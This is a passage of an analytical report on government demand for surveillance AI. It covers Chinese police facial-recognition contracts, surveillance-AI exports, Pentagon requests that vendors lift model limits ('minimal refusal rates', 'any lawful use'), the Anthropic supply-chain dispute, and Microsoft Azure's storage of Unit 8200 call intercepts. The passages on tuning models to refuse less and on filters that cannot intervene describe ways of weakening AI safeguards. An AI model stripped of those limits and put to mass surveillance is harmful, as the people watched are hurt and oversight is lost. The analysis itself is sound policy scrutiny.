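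The effect held when the economists controlled for the value of the contract, the wealth of the area and the tasks the police had requested. They did this because places with many cameras may also be rich and well connected, so any contract there could help a firm more. The effect also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and then firms working for their home province. It held among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, where one more contract adds little to the company's reputation, and when they counted only software that works on video, which needs the most data. The two groups of firms had been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts.

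Two weaknesses remain. Beraja and colleagues never saw a firm receive or use police data, so they used the number of cameras as a proxy. They quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm saying that government data are the biggest source "for AI firms like us", which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't show what happened under any particular contract. The neural network also identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time in tests, so it may have classified some police products as commercial. Stricter sorting gave the same result, which makes this less worrying.

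### Contracts that followed unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether facial recognition helps an autocratic government keep control, and whether the government's purchases help the industry in return. They used largely the same firms, contracts and software records as the earlier work, so their results do not independently confirm the earlier ones. They added 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports.

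Police agencies bought more facial recognition and more cameras in the three months after local unrest. The purchases seem to have reduced later unrest. Certain weather makes unrest more likely, and this effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had bought one standard deviation more AI, and about half as large where they had also bought more cameras. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no difference. Of the findings in the two studies, the reduction in unrest comes closest to measuring what the systems did to people.

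The economists then called a police contract "politically motivated" if unrest in the prefecture had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years after their first such contract, firms had released about ten more products, an increase of 48.6%. About five were commercial, three or four were for government, and the rest had no clear customer. How large the effect is depends on the comparison:

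| Comparison | Extra products | Of which commercial |
|---|---|---|
| With firms that had no contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| The same, with unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| With firms whose contracts came from other public bodies in similarly restless places | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| The same, allowing for the size of the firm and the contract | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The weather comparison addresses the concern that booming cities have both more protests and more new software, since thunderstorms have no connection with the software trade. The estimates in the last row are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The economists argue that controlling for the contract's value goes too far, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. That is a fair point, but it also means some of the gain may come from the size of police contracts and have little to do with surveillance. SCCEI's *Autocracy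 and AI Innovation* gives different figures, about three government and four commercial products, because it summarizes a 2021 draft of the research.

Firms with these contracts were also three times as likely to begin exporting, but this result is weaker than it sounds. The increase was 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, and the margin of error extends almost to zero. Only 1% of the firms that won such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The estimated increase is larger than that share, presumably because the calculation gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries. If so, a few large companies account for most of the increase.

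Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the political motive from the timing and didn't observe it. A police force might buy cameras after a protest because the protest released money for a purchase it already wanted. For a vendor, though, the motive may matter less than the customer, because police demand seems to stimulate a firm whether or not the police are worried about protesters. They found that firms produced at most slightly less commercial software after police contracts signed in quiet periods than after those that followed unrest.

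### More products, or different ones

Both studies count registered products. A count gives the same weight to a minor tool and to a system that tracks people across a city, and it doesn't measure whether either harmed anyone. Commercial software isn't necessarily harmless, since a product that follows individual shoppers around a store is surveillance by most definitions. Some of the growth in commercial software may therefore be surveillance sold to new customers, but the published figures don't show how much.

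A higher product count also doesn't show that the firms changed direction. Firms with police contracts had on average 9.4 commercial and 7.8 government products before their first contract, so 55% were commercial. Only 39% of the extra products associated with data-rich contracts were commercial, which suggests that police data shifted the firms towards government work. After unrest, however, about 60% of the extra products with a clear customer were commercial, roughly the same share as before the contracts. These comparisons of averages are rough, but the evidence that police contracts increase the number of products firms build is much stronger than the evidence that they change the kind.

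The setting also limits the conclusions, because the contracts date from 2013 to 2019 and concern one technology in one country. Police there hold huge amounts of video that private firms can't get elsewhere. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Language models learn mostly from text, much of which is public, so police files probably matter less to companies that sell language models. A contract can also forbid the vendor to train on the customer's records. The vendor then couldn't reuse the data, which is the direct route in the economic model, but it could still reuse the tools it built. For example, a firm that learns to process a million recordings a day for a ministry can sell the same service to an insurer. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could also apply to health records and satellite images,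 and mention a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon, but they didn't test this.

### Whether firms specialise after a government order

In the 2022 study, the economists contrast their result with earlier research on artificial limbs, which they cite as evidence that firms tend to specialise after a government order. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, studied American patents around the Civil War and the First World War. They closely read and coded about 1,200 patents, then trained a model to apply the same coding to some 750,000. In both wars, patents for artificial limbs rose to about 2.6 times the level predicted by the trend in other medical and mechanical patents.

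During the Civil War, the Union paid makers of artificial limbs a fixed price, usually $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and let wounded soldiers choose among approved makers. In their patents, inventors began to emphasize cheap, simple production while also emphasizing comfort. By the First World War, officials and army doctors chose the limbs, and they wanted veterans back at work. Inventors turned to attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking and focused less on comfort.

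This is better evidence about the direction of innovation than either Chinese study provides, because the product was the same and the buyers wanted different things from it. It is especially relevant to surveillance because inventors emphasized comfort less once wearers no longer chose their own limbs, and the people a police system searches for don't choose the system either. But the wars were fifty years apart, and much else had changed. Clemens and Rogers are also less sure of their findings on comfort and attachments than of those on cost, because other kinds of patent offer few good comparisons.

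They also measured what patents emphasised, which does not show that firms gave up their other products. The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they seem to. A government order can steer engineers towards the qualities the buyer wants, and the firm can then sell products with those qualities to other customers. This is more troubling than pure specialisation, because a firm that served only the police would at least not sell the results to anyone else.

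### Vision research and the export trade

Much of the research these firms draw on was already about people. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, published in final form in *Nature* in June 2025, links more than 19,000 papers on computer vision, which teaches machines to interpret images, to more than 23,000 later patents. In a random sample of 100, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans, according to Nature Asia (2025), and the papers often described people as "objects". The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, with the United States and China far ahead of other countries.

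"Extracting data about humans" is a very wide category. It includes pedestrian detection for self-driving cars, which need to know that someone is in the road but not who. The researchers also counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained certain words. Those words show that the applicant had thought of using the technology for surveillance, but not that anyone sold or bought it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in its survey of papers from 2015 to 2019. It counted only algorithms that could be used to watch individuals or groups, such as facial recognition, because only a small part of computer vision may be relevant to any one use.

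Neither project covered government contracts, so neither shows whether customers steered the research. They do help explain why a police request can take little work to meet. When the technique is already published, the vendor mostly has to adapt it.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) provides the newest evidence on sales to other buyers after a system's release. The researchers collected 1,636 international surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021, starting with a Carnegie Endowment bibliography and then searching the companies' websites and press coverage. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215). Together they account for only 28% of the total, so companies in many other countries sell these systems too.

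Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, compared with their imports of other advanced technologies such as robots. They were also more likely to buy it from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. American exports did not follow this pattern. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the Chinese government's own demand for surveillance gave Chinese firms their advantage abroad. This fits the earlier finding on exporters, but the trade data are at the country level, and nobody has used them to trace a product from a Chinese police contract to a foreign police force.

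The data on deals come mostly from public announcements, so secret sales are missing. American firms might also keep quiet about sales to autocrats, but leaving the United States out of the comparison barely changed the results. In autocracies and weak democracies, the imports during unrest coincided with a wider decline in democratic institutions. The economists found no such decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI, which suggests a system's effect depends heavily on who buys it.

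## Requests to remove a model's limits

A model may be able to do what a customer wants but decline to, or the vendor's rules may forbid it. The customer can then ask the vendor to remove the limit rather than build a new function. Such a request can do well in a ranking like RICE, because deleting a sentence from a policy takes almost no effort. Removing a limit also adds nothing to the product that an outsider might notice.

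### Where the limits sit

A vendor can limit a model through training, filters, a usage policy and customer contracts. Filters are separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and can block or record an exchange. The usage policy covers customers in general, but a contract can loosen it or add to it for one customer.

Some requests for fewer limits are reasonable. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute described below. A vendor can safely answer questions from a known disease control agency that it would not answer for a stranger.

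Governments also buy separate versions of a model. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The ruling describes how it differed from the commercial product:

| Place | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic supplies dedicated models for national security users |
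| Filters | They detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | They give prompts a risk score that Anthropic can't see, and they can't intervene |
| Policy and contract | The general usage policy applies | Fewer restrictions apply, so the Pentagon may analyse foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and do some intelligence collection |

The Pentagon's terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which uses weapons that select and attack targets without a human. But the Pentagon had only promised to observe these limits. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts, a common problem in closed environments.

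### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task largely by itself. The office also expected the companies to understand national security needs better as a result.

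*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, describes an information-sharing provision in all four agreements between the Pentagon and AI companies. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for its own uses, and brief them on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". In return, the companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and what future models might do, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. One purpose was the "iterative refinement" of models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

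This is joint engineering like IBM's work with the New York police, except that the product is a model that millions of other people also use. The test datasets could matter most, because a customer that supplies them helps decide what counts as a better model. If the tests include questions the model currently declines, each refusal may be counted as a failure that needs fixing. But no public evidence shows that the Pentagon's data or briefings have changed the models these companies sell to everyone else.

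Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her reading is plausible because the published passages mention intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, but the government blacked out much of the rest, including the descriptions of new deliverables added to later versions.

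The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers this a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessors. Her objection is especially strong for requests to remove limits, because a vendor that wants the next contract has a reason to conclude that removing a limit is safe.

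### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The release includes an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003. It lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and describes them as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to stop refusing.

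According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the publication requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the OpenAI document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked the publication to disregard that confirmation. Within days, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the government would share the correct one later, but gave no date.

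OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be a draft proposed by the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would also be true if an earlier signed version, since replaced, had contained the phrase, but OpenAI's denial covers that case too.

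OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed this wording, but whether OpenAI ever accepted it is unknown. A separate form, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003, but it doesn't settle which text they were agreeing to. The next version, signed on 27 February, has the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government has blacked out everything under it. OpenAI or the Pentagon could settle this by publishing the signed text. The Intercept, which has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, isn't neutral, though the documents came from the government.

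Even the signed contract would not show how often the Pentagon's model refuses requests. A vendor can reduce refusals without being required to, and a contractual requirement to reduce them can go unenforced if nobody measures the result.

The phrase also poorly specifies what a government might legitimately want. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, whatever the reason. Suppose analysts send a model 10,000 requests in a month and it declines 200. In 190 cases it mistook ordinary work, such as translating an intercepted message about explosives, for something dangerous. In the other ten, someone asked it to sort people by their political opinions. Fixing all the mistakes lowers the refusal rate from 2% to 0.1%, and the only way to reduce it further is to carry out requests that the limit was meant to stop. A contract could instead list the kinds of work the model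 must not refuse and leave its other refusals in place. A reviewer could then see what the customer was asking for.

### What "any lawful use" permits

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract to buy AI services. A vendor that accepts this language gives up its own restrictions on use and leaves the law as the only limit.

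The effect therefore depends on what the law forbids. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on a widely read blog, goes through the rules on surveillance. Its anonymous contributors are not lawyers, but they consulted an expert in national security law, and their account of bought data largely agrees with that of Faiza Patel in Just Security. The table summarises their account, which is itself a simplification:

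| Use by the government | Position under current law |
|---|---|
| Watching foreigners abroad, one at a time or in bulk | Lawful |
| Tapping the calls of one American at home | Lawful with a court's permission |
| Looking up one American in data gathered during a search for foreigners | Lawful as a targeted search |
| Searching the same data for all Americans at once | Unlawful |
| Analysing data on Americans bought from a company | Lawful, with an exception for some phone location records |

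Agencies maintain that even the exception for location records doesn't cover purchases.

A vendor can also misread the rules by taking a word in its ordinary sense. The post says the government uses "collecting" only for searching its databases and calls filling them "gathering". A Director of National Intelligence could therefore deny under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. If a vendor's contract prohibits mass "collection", the customer may not think the ban covers gathering the data, which is the step the vendor meant to prohibit.

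Bought data is the largest gap. The contributors describe a model that reads every message in a purchased database and scores each citizen for presumed loyalty. They believe this would be lawful.

Some rules are also easier to change than others. Congress has to amend a statute, but a president can replace an executive order and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. The government's lawyers can also change their view of what existing law permits. Under George W. Bush, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that the president could authorise the bulk collection of Americans' call and internet records without warrants. The programme later moved under statutes and a special court, and Congress eventually ended it. A vendor bound to permit any lawful use in those years would have had to rely on its customer's legal opinion, which it might not have been allowed to read.

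### OpenAI's limits and the critics' answer

OpenAI accepted the principle but says it kept its limits. It reached its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the government cut ties with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It relies on contract terms and three practical safeguards: the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the filters and other protections around it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users.

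The contract wording that OpenAI first published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning existing surveillance law. Read literally, this adds very little to the law, because it doesn't forbid monitoring that is subject to some constraint and doesn't mention purchased data.

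On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language saying that the system must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" using personal data bought from companies. Axios's observation that the agreement did not explicitly rule out the analysis of purchased data therefore applies only to the original wording. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That may be the most important concession, although it isn't in the clauses OpenAI quotes.

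The amendment is an improvement, but "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover data on Americans that turns up during a search for foreigners. It is also unclear whether records sold without names count as "personal or identifiable information". Lermen and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes identify who wrote an anonymous text, so a vendor would want the contract to settle whether such records are covered before the first search.

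OpenAI also says later changes in the law won't weaken the limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. The Astral Codex Ten contributors and the expert they consulted doubt this. The contract gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on autonomous weapons, but its main clause refers to "applicable law" without a date. The years in names such as "National Security Act of 1947" are part of the titles and don't fix a version. A court would start from this wording rather than from OpenAI's explanation of what it intended. As the contributors understand it, courts don't usually apply the law as it stood at signing unless a contract clearly provides for that.

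The contributors also reject the idea that a model in the cloud can't power an autonomous weapon, since it could steer a drone from a distance as a human pilot does. They think only OpenAI's technical safeguards could make a difference, and only if OpenAI may use them to block lawful uses. OpenAI says it has full discretion over these safeguards. If that includes blocking lawful uses, OpenAI has the kind of veto that Hegseth said no vendor would get. Otherwise, the safeguards can stop only what was already illegal.

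The contract section most likely to answer this, "System Oversight", is entirely blacked out. The Intercept (2026) had warned in March that the public should not expect proof of OpenAI's claims. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, written shortly after the deal, called the claim about mass surveillance misleading at best. The evidence since then supports a milder conclusion. OpenAI negotiated written limits that go beyond the law in at least one respect, the use of purchased data, but outsiders can't tell whether anything enforces them. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no oversight section.

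Tech Policy Press was perplexed that OpenAI could obtain two limits that had just derailed Anthropic's negotiations. The companies' framing may explain the difference. OpenAI agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes and presented its limits as a description of what the law and the Pentagon's own policy already required, while Anthropic wanted exceptions that would apply even where the law allowed the use. A government that objects to a private company having a veto can accept OpenAI's framing more easily, even if the wording ends up nearly the same.

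### Anthropic's refusal and the two rulings

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had already loosened its restrictions once, since Claude Gov started with fewer than the commercial product. Each concession was small compared with the one before, but by January 2026 the Pentagon had nearly everything it had asked for.

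Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that a model used for domestic surveillance might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons alone. But in his public statement, he supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

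At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

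Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and said the company had demanded an approval role in military decisions. He later traced the second claim to a December 2025 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could hardly rely on a tool that required such calls, but the Pentagon would have needed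 to call only for uses the contract prohibited, and the alternative was a limit with no exceptions.

Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day, 9 March, because the government had relied on two different statutes:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | Section 3252, on supply chain risks in military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
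| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider ban | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: found the measures unlawful | 25 September: upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand, which violates the Fifth. She also found that the designation didn't fit the statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is in the Pentagon's systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested on its distrust of the company.

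Anthropic did not win every point. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also did not hold that the Pentagon must accept a vendor's limits, since it remains free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court took a different view of the same events in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), written by Judge Gregory Katsas. The case concerns the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude after Anthropic declined to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority found "ample support" for that decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The court reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights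 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The majority's concerns had surfaced at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried the model was still unpredictable, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But every large model is a black box in this sense, as the government conceded in California. If unpredictability alone justified an exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI vendor. Anthropic differed from other vendors in that the government did not trust it, and the two courts disagreed about whether that distrust was a legitimate reason or a cover for retaliation.

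On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

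Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while the California ruling against the wider ban stands. MeriTalk described a similar split after the early rulings in April. Other vendors that refuse a government's request can also win in court on free speech and still lose the customer and its contractors. Google, OpenAI and xAI have meanwhile signed follow-up agreements for the classified networks.

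### Who should set the limits

Vendors also remove limits without any public dispute. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, the year of its Pentagon agreement, Google reversed a pledge not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Both limits were voluntary, so the companies could drop them when they chose. Doing so removed an obstacle to selling to the military, though neither change proves that a customer asked for it.

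That is one reason to want governments to set the limits. Supporters of the Pentagon put the case more strongly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A military that buys from ten vendors also can't easily plan an operation around ten private lists of forbidden uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the government here.

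Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf worries that private companies can decide matters of war that are the obligations of states, including which guardrails constrain a military. She distrusts both the companies and the Pentagon, so giving the decision to either one alone wouldn't resolve her objection.

The reply is that declining to sell something is different from governing. Anthropic didn't try to stop the Pentagon from buying another model, and Amodei offered to help with the move to a new supplier. Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The remaining dispute is whether a vendor may sell a product for most uses and withhold it for a few. Buyers and sellers often attach conditions to sales, and the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's for nearly two years while giving the company security clearances and more work. If the two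 sides can no longer agree on conditions, the obvious result is that they stop trading.

This reply is weaker when the government has no real alternative or its operations already depend on the product, because the vendor's refusal then comes close to a veto, even if the vendor doesn't call it one. The vendor can reduce this problem by stating its limits before the sale and keeping them stable, as Anthropic largely did. Hegseth's remark about other vendors also suggests that he didn't consider Claude irreplaceable.

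One company's refusal may protect nobody, though, if other vendors will do the work. Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced models off the classified networks. It may have helped improve the terms, since OpenAI tightened its wording on bought data within days, during a public argument about that issue. But OpenAI might have revised the deal anyway, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the original "definitely rushed".

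The argument that vendors should defer to elected government is strongest where a legislature has made a choice. Congress has written detailed rules on wiretapping for foreign intelligence, and a vendor that adds its own restrictions there is second-guessing them. Congress has not settled whether the government needs a warrant for data it buys, since the bill to require one stalled in the Senate. A vendor that declines to analyse such data is not overriding a clear decision by Congress, because the lack of a law need not be treated as permission.

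Neither side's argument does much to protect foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. Anthropic's limit covered mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's covers "U.S. persons and nationals". Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* objects that companies with customers worldwide treat their non-American users as acceptable collateral. Under either contract, the Pentagon could use the model for mass surveillance abroad if American law allowed it.

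## Requests for storage, scale and a private environment

A government customer may need only more storage space to make mass surveillance possible, without asking a vendor to add a function or lift a restriction. Cloud companies rent out storage and computing power in their own data centres, and customers often ask for more of both. Any large firm might make the requests in this table.

| Request | Why an ordinary customer makes it | What it adds when the files are intercepted calls |
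|---|---|---|
| More storage | Records pile up | The agency no longer has to choose whose calls to keep |
| A separate area with tighter security | To protect trade secrets or patients' records | Fewer of the vendor's staff can see what is there |
| Access from the customer's own premises | Staff want to work in their usual systems | Analysts can use the archive from their bases |
| Translation | Letters arrive in foreign languages | Analysts can read calls in a language they don't speak |
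| A higher limit on data transfers | Backups, or a change of supplier | The agency can move the archive quickly if someone starts asking about it |

Translation adds a capability to a service. The other requests change how much the service can process, where people can use it, or who can see into it. None of them specifies a person or a purpose. But if an agency can already tap a whole telephone network and discards most calls because it lacks storage, an order for more storage is enough to turn targeted surveillance into mass surveillance.

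### How Unit 8200 came to use Azure

Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit whose engineers worked with Microsoft's, was reportedly in roughly that position in 2021. Most of what the public knows about its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, comes from +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters spoke to 11 unnamed people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

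The idea of watching everyone came before the use of cloud storage. In 2015 a wave of stabbings hit Israel and the West Bank, and many of the attackers were Palestinian teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command, later wrote that traditional intelligence agencies are helpless against someone who may not know the day before that he will attack. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". Sariel had a point about the limits of targeted surveillance, since an agency can't choose its targets in advance if nothing marks them out.

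He took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, and that November he met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the company's headquarters. According to +972 Magazine's sources, he won Nadella's support for a customised and segregated area within Azure. The unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data there, including secret and top secret material. By early 2022 engineers from both sides were building the system, and an internal Microsoft document described their contact as "daily, top down and bottom up". Some of Microsoft's engineers had served in the unit.

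Before moving to Azure, the unit kept the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it defined as suspects on its own servers. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions. Several Israeli sources described the aim as "a million calls an hour". The unit usually kept the audio for about a month, and longer if it wanted to, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. An officer who becomes interested in someone can therefore listen to calls that person made weeks earlier, before anyone suspected them.

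The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and the share of this data that belonged to Unit 8200 is unknown, though reports often attribute the whole figure to the unit's call archive. +972 Magazine equates the total to about 200 million hours of audio, or 57.5 megabytes an hour. If the unit reached its aim of a million calls an hour and the average call lasted two minutes, it would record 800,000 hours of audio a day. A month of calls would then take up about 1,400 terabytes, or 12% of the total. The archive could therefore have reached full scale and still been a minor part of what the Israeli military stored in the Netherlands.

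It is less clear that the unit needed Microsoft. Sources said military servers alone could not hold the intelligence on millions of people. But one person familiar with the project said that buying servers and processors would have been significantly cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, and another said Sariel used "cloud" and "Microsoft" as buzzwords to win a huge budget. If they are right, the unit could have built the archive itself, but Azure provided the storage sooner and helped Sariel win his superiors' support for the project.

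Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Others insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks, but nobody outside the unit can check either claim.

### What Microsoft and the army deny

Microsoft told +972 Magazine that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity and protecting Israel from attacks by states and terrorists. It said that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that the unit had wanted to test security protections that Microsoft also offers to retailers, banks and consultancies. The company said it had never been aware of its services being used to surveil civilians or collect their calls.

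The Israeli military first said that its agreements with civilian companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law. After the article appeared, it added that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. Taken literally, that statement is hard to believe, because Microsoft had already said publicly that it sold cloud and translation services to the defence ministry. Microsoft later confirmed that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands.

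Microsoft's denial is more plausible, at least for its head office. Summaries of the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians, and the documents apparently never stated the project's ultimate goal. One intelligence source said the unit gave executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary clearer hints, telling them that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Arab News, citing The Guardian, reported concerns that Microsoft's staff in Israel had concealed details of the work from upper management. If so, managers may have told the truth about what they knew, while some employees could have told them what the project was for.

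Some Israeli officials saw the risk long before Microsoft's managers said they did. In 2022 the Justice Ministry noted that French and German law required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that courts might order cloud companies to restrict services to Israel, but the project continued.

### Two investigations

Microsoft (2025) published the result of its first review in May 2025, after employee protests and Associated Press reporting on the army's use of its products. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds.

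The Guardian published its article on 6 August. On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services, including some cloud storage and AI, for a unit of the defence ministry that he did not name. He said the review had found evidence for "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

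News reports made the finding sound stronger. *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek, said the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians. Neither Smith's statement nor Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in 2026 with the factual findings unchanged, went that far. Microsoft had confirmed the storage and the AI use, but not what the files contained.

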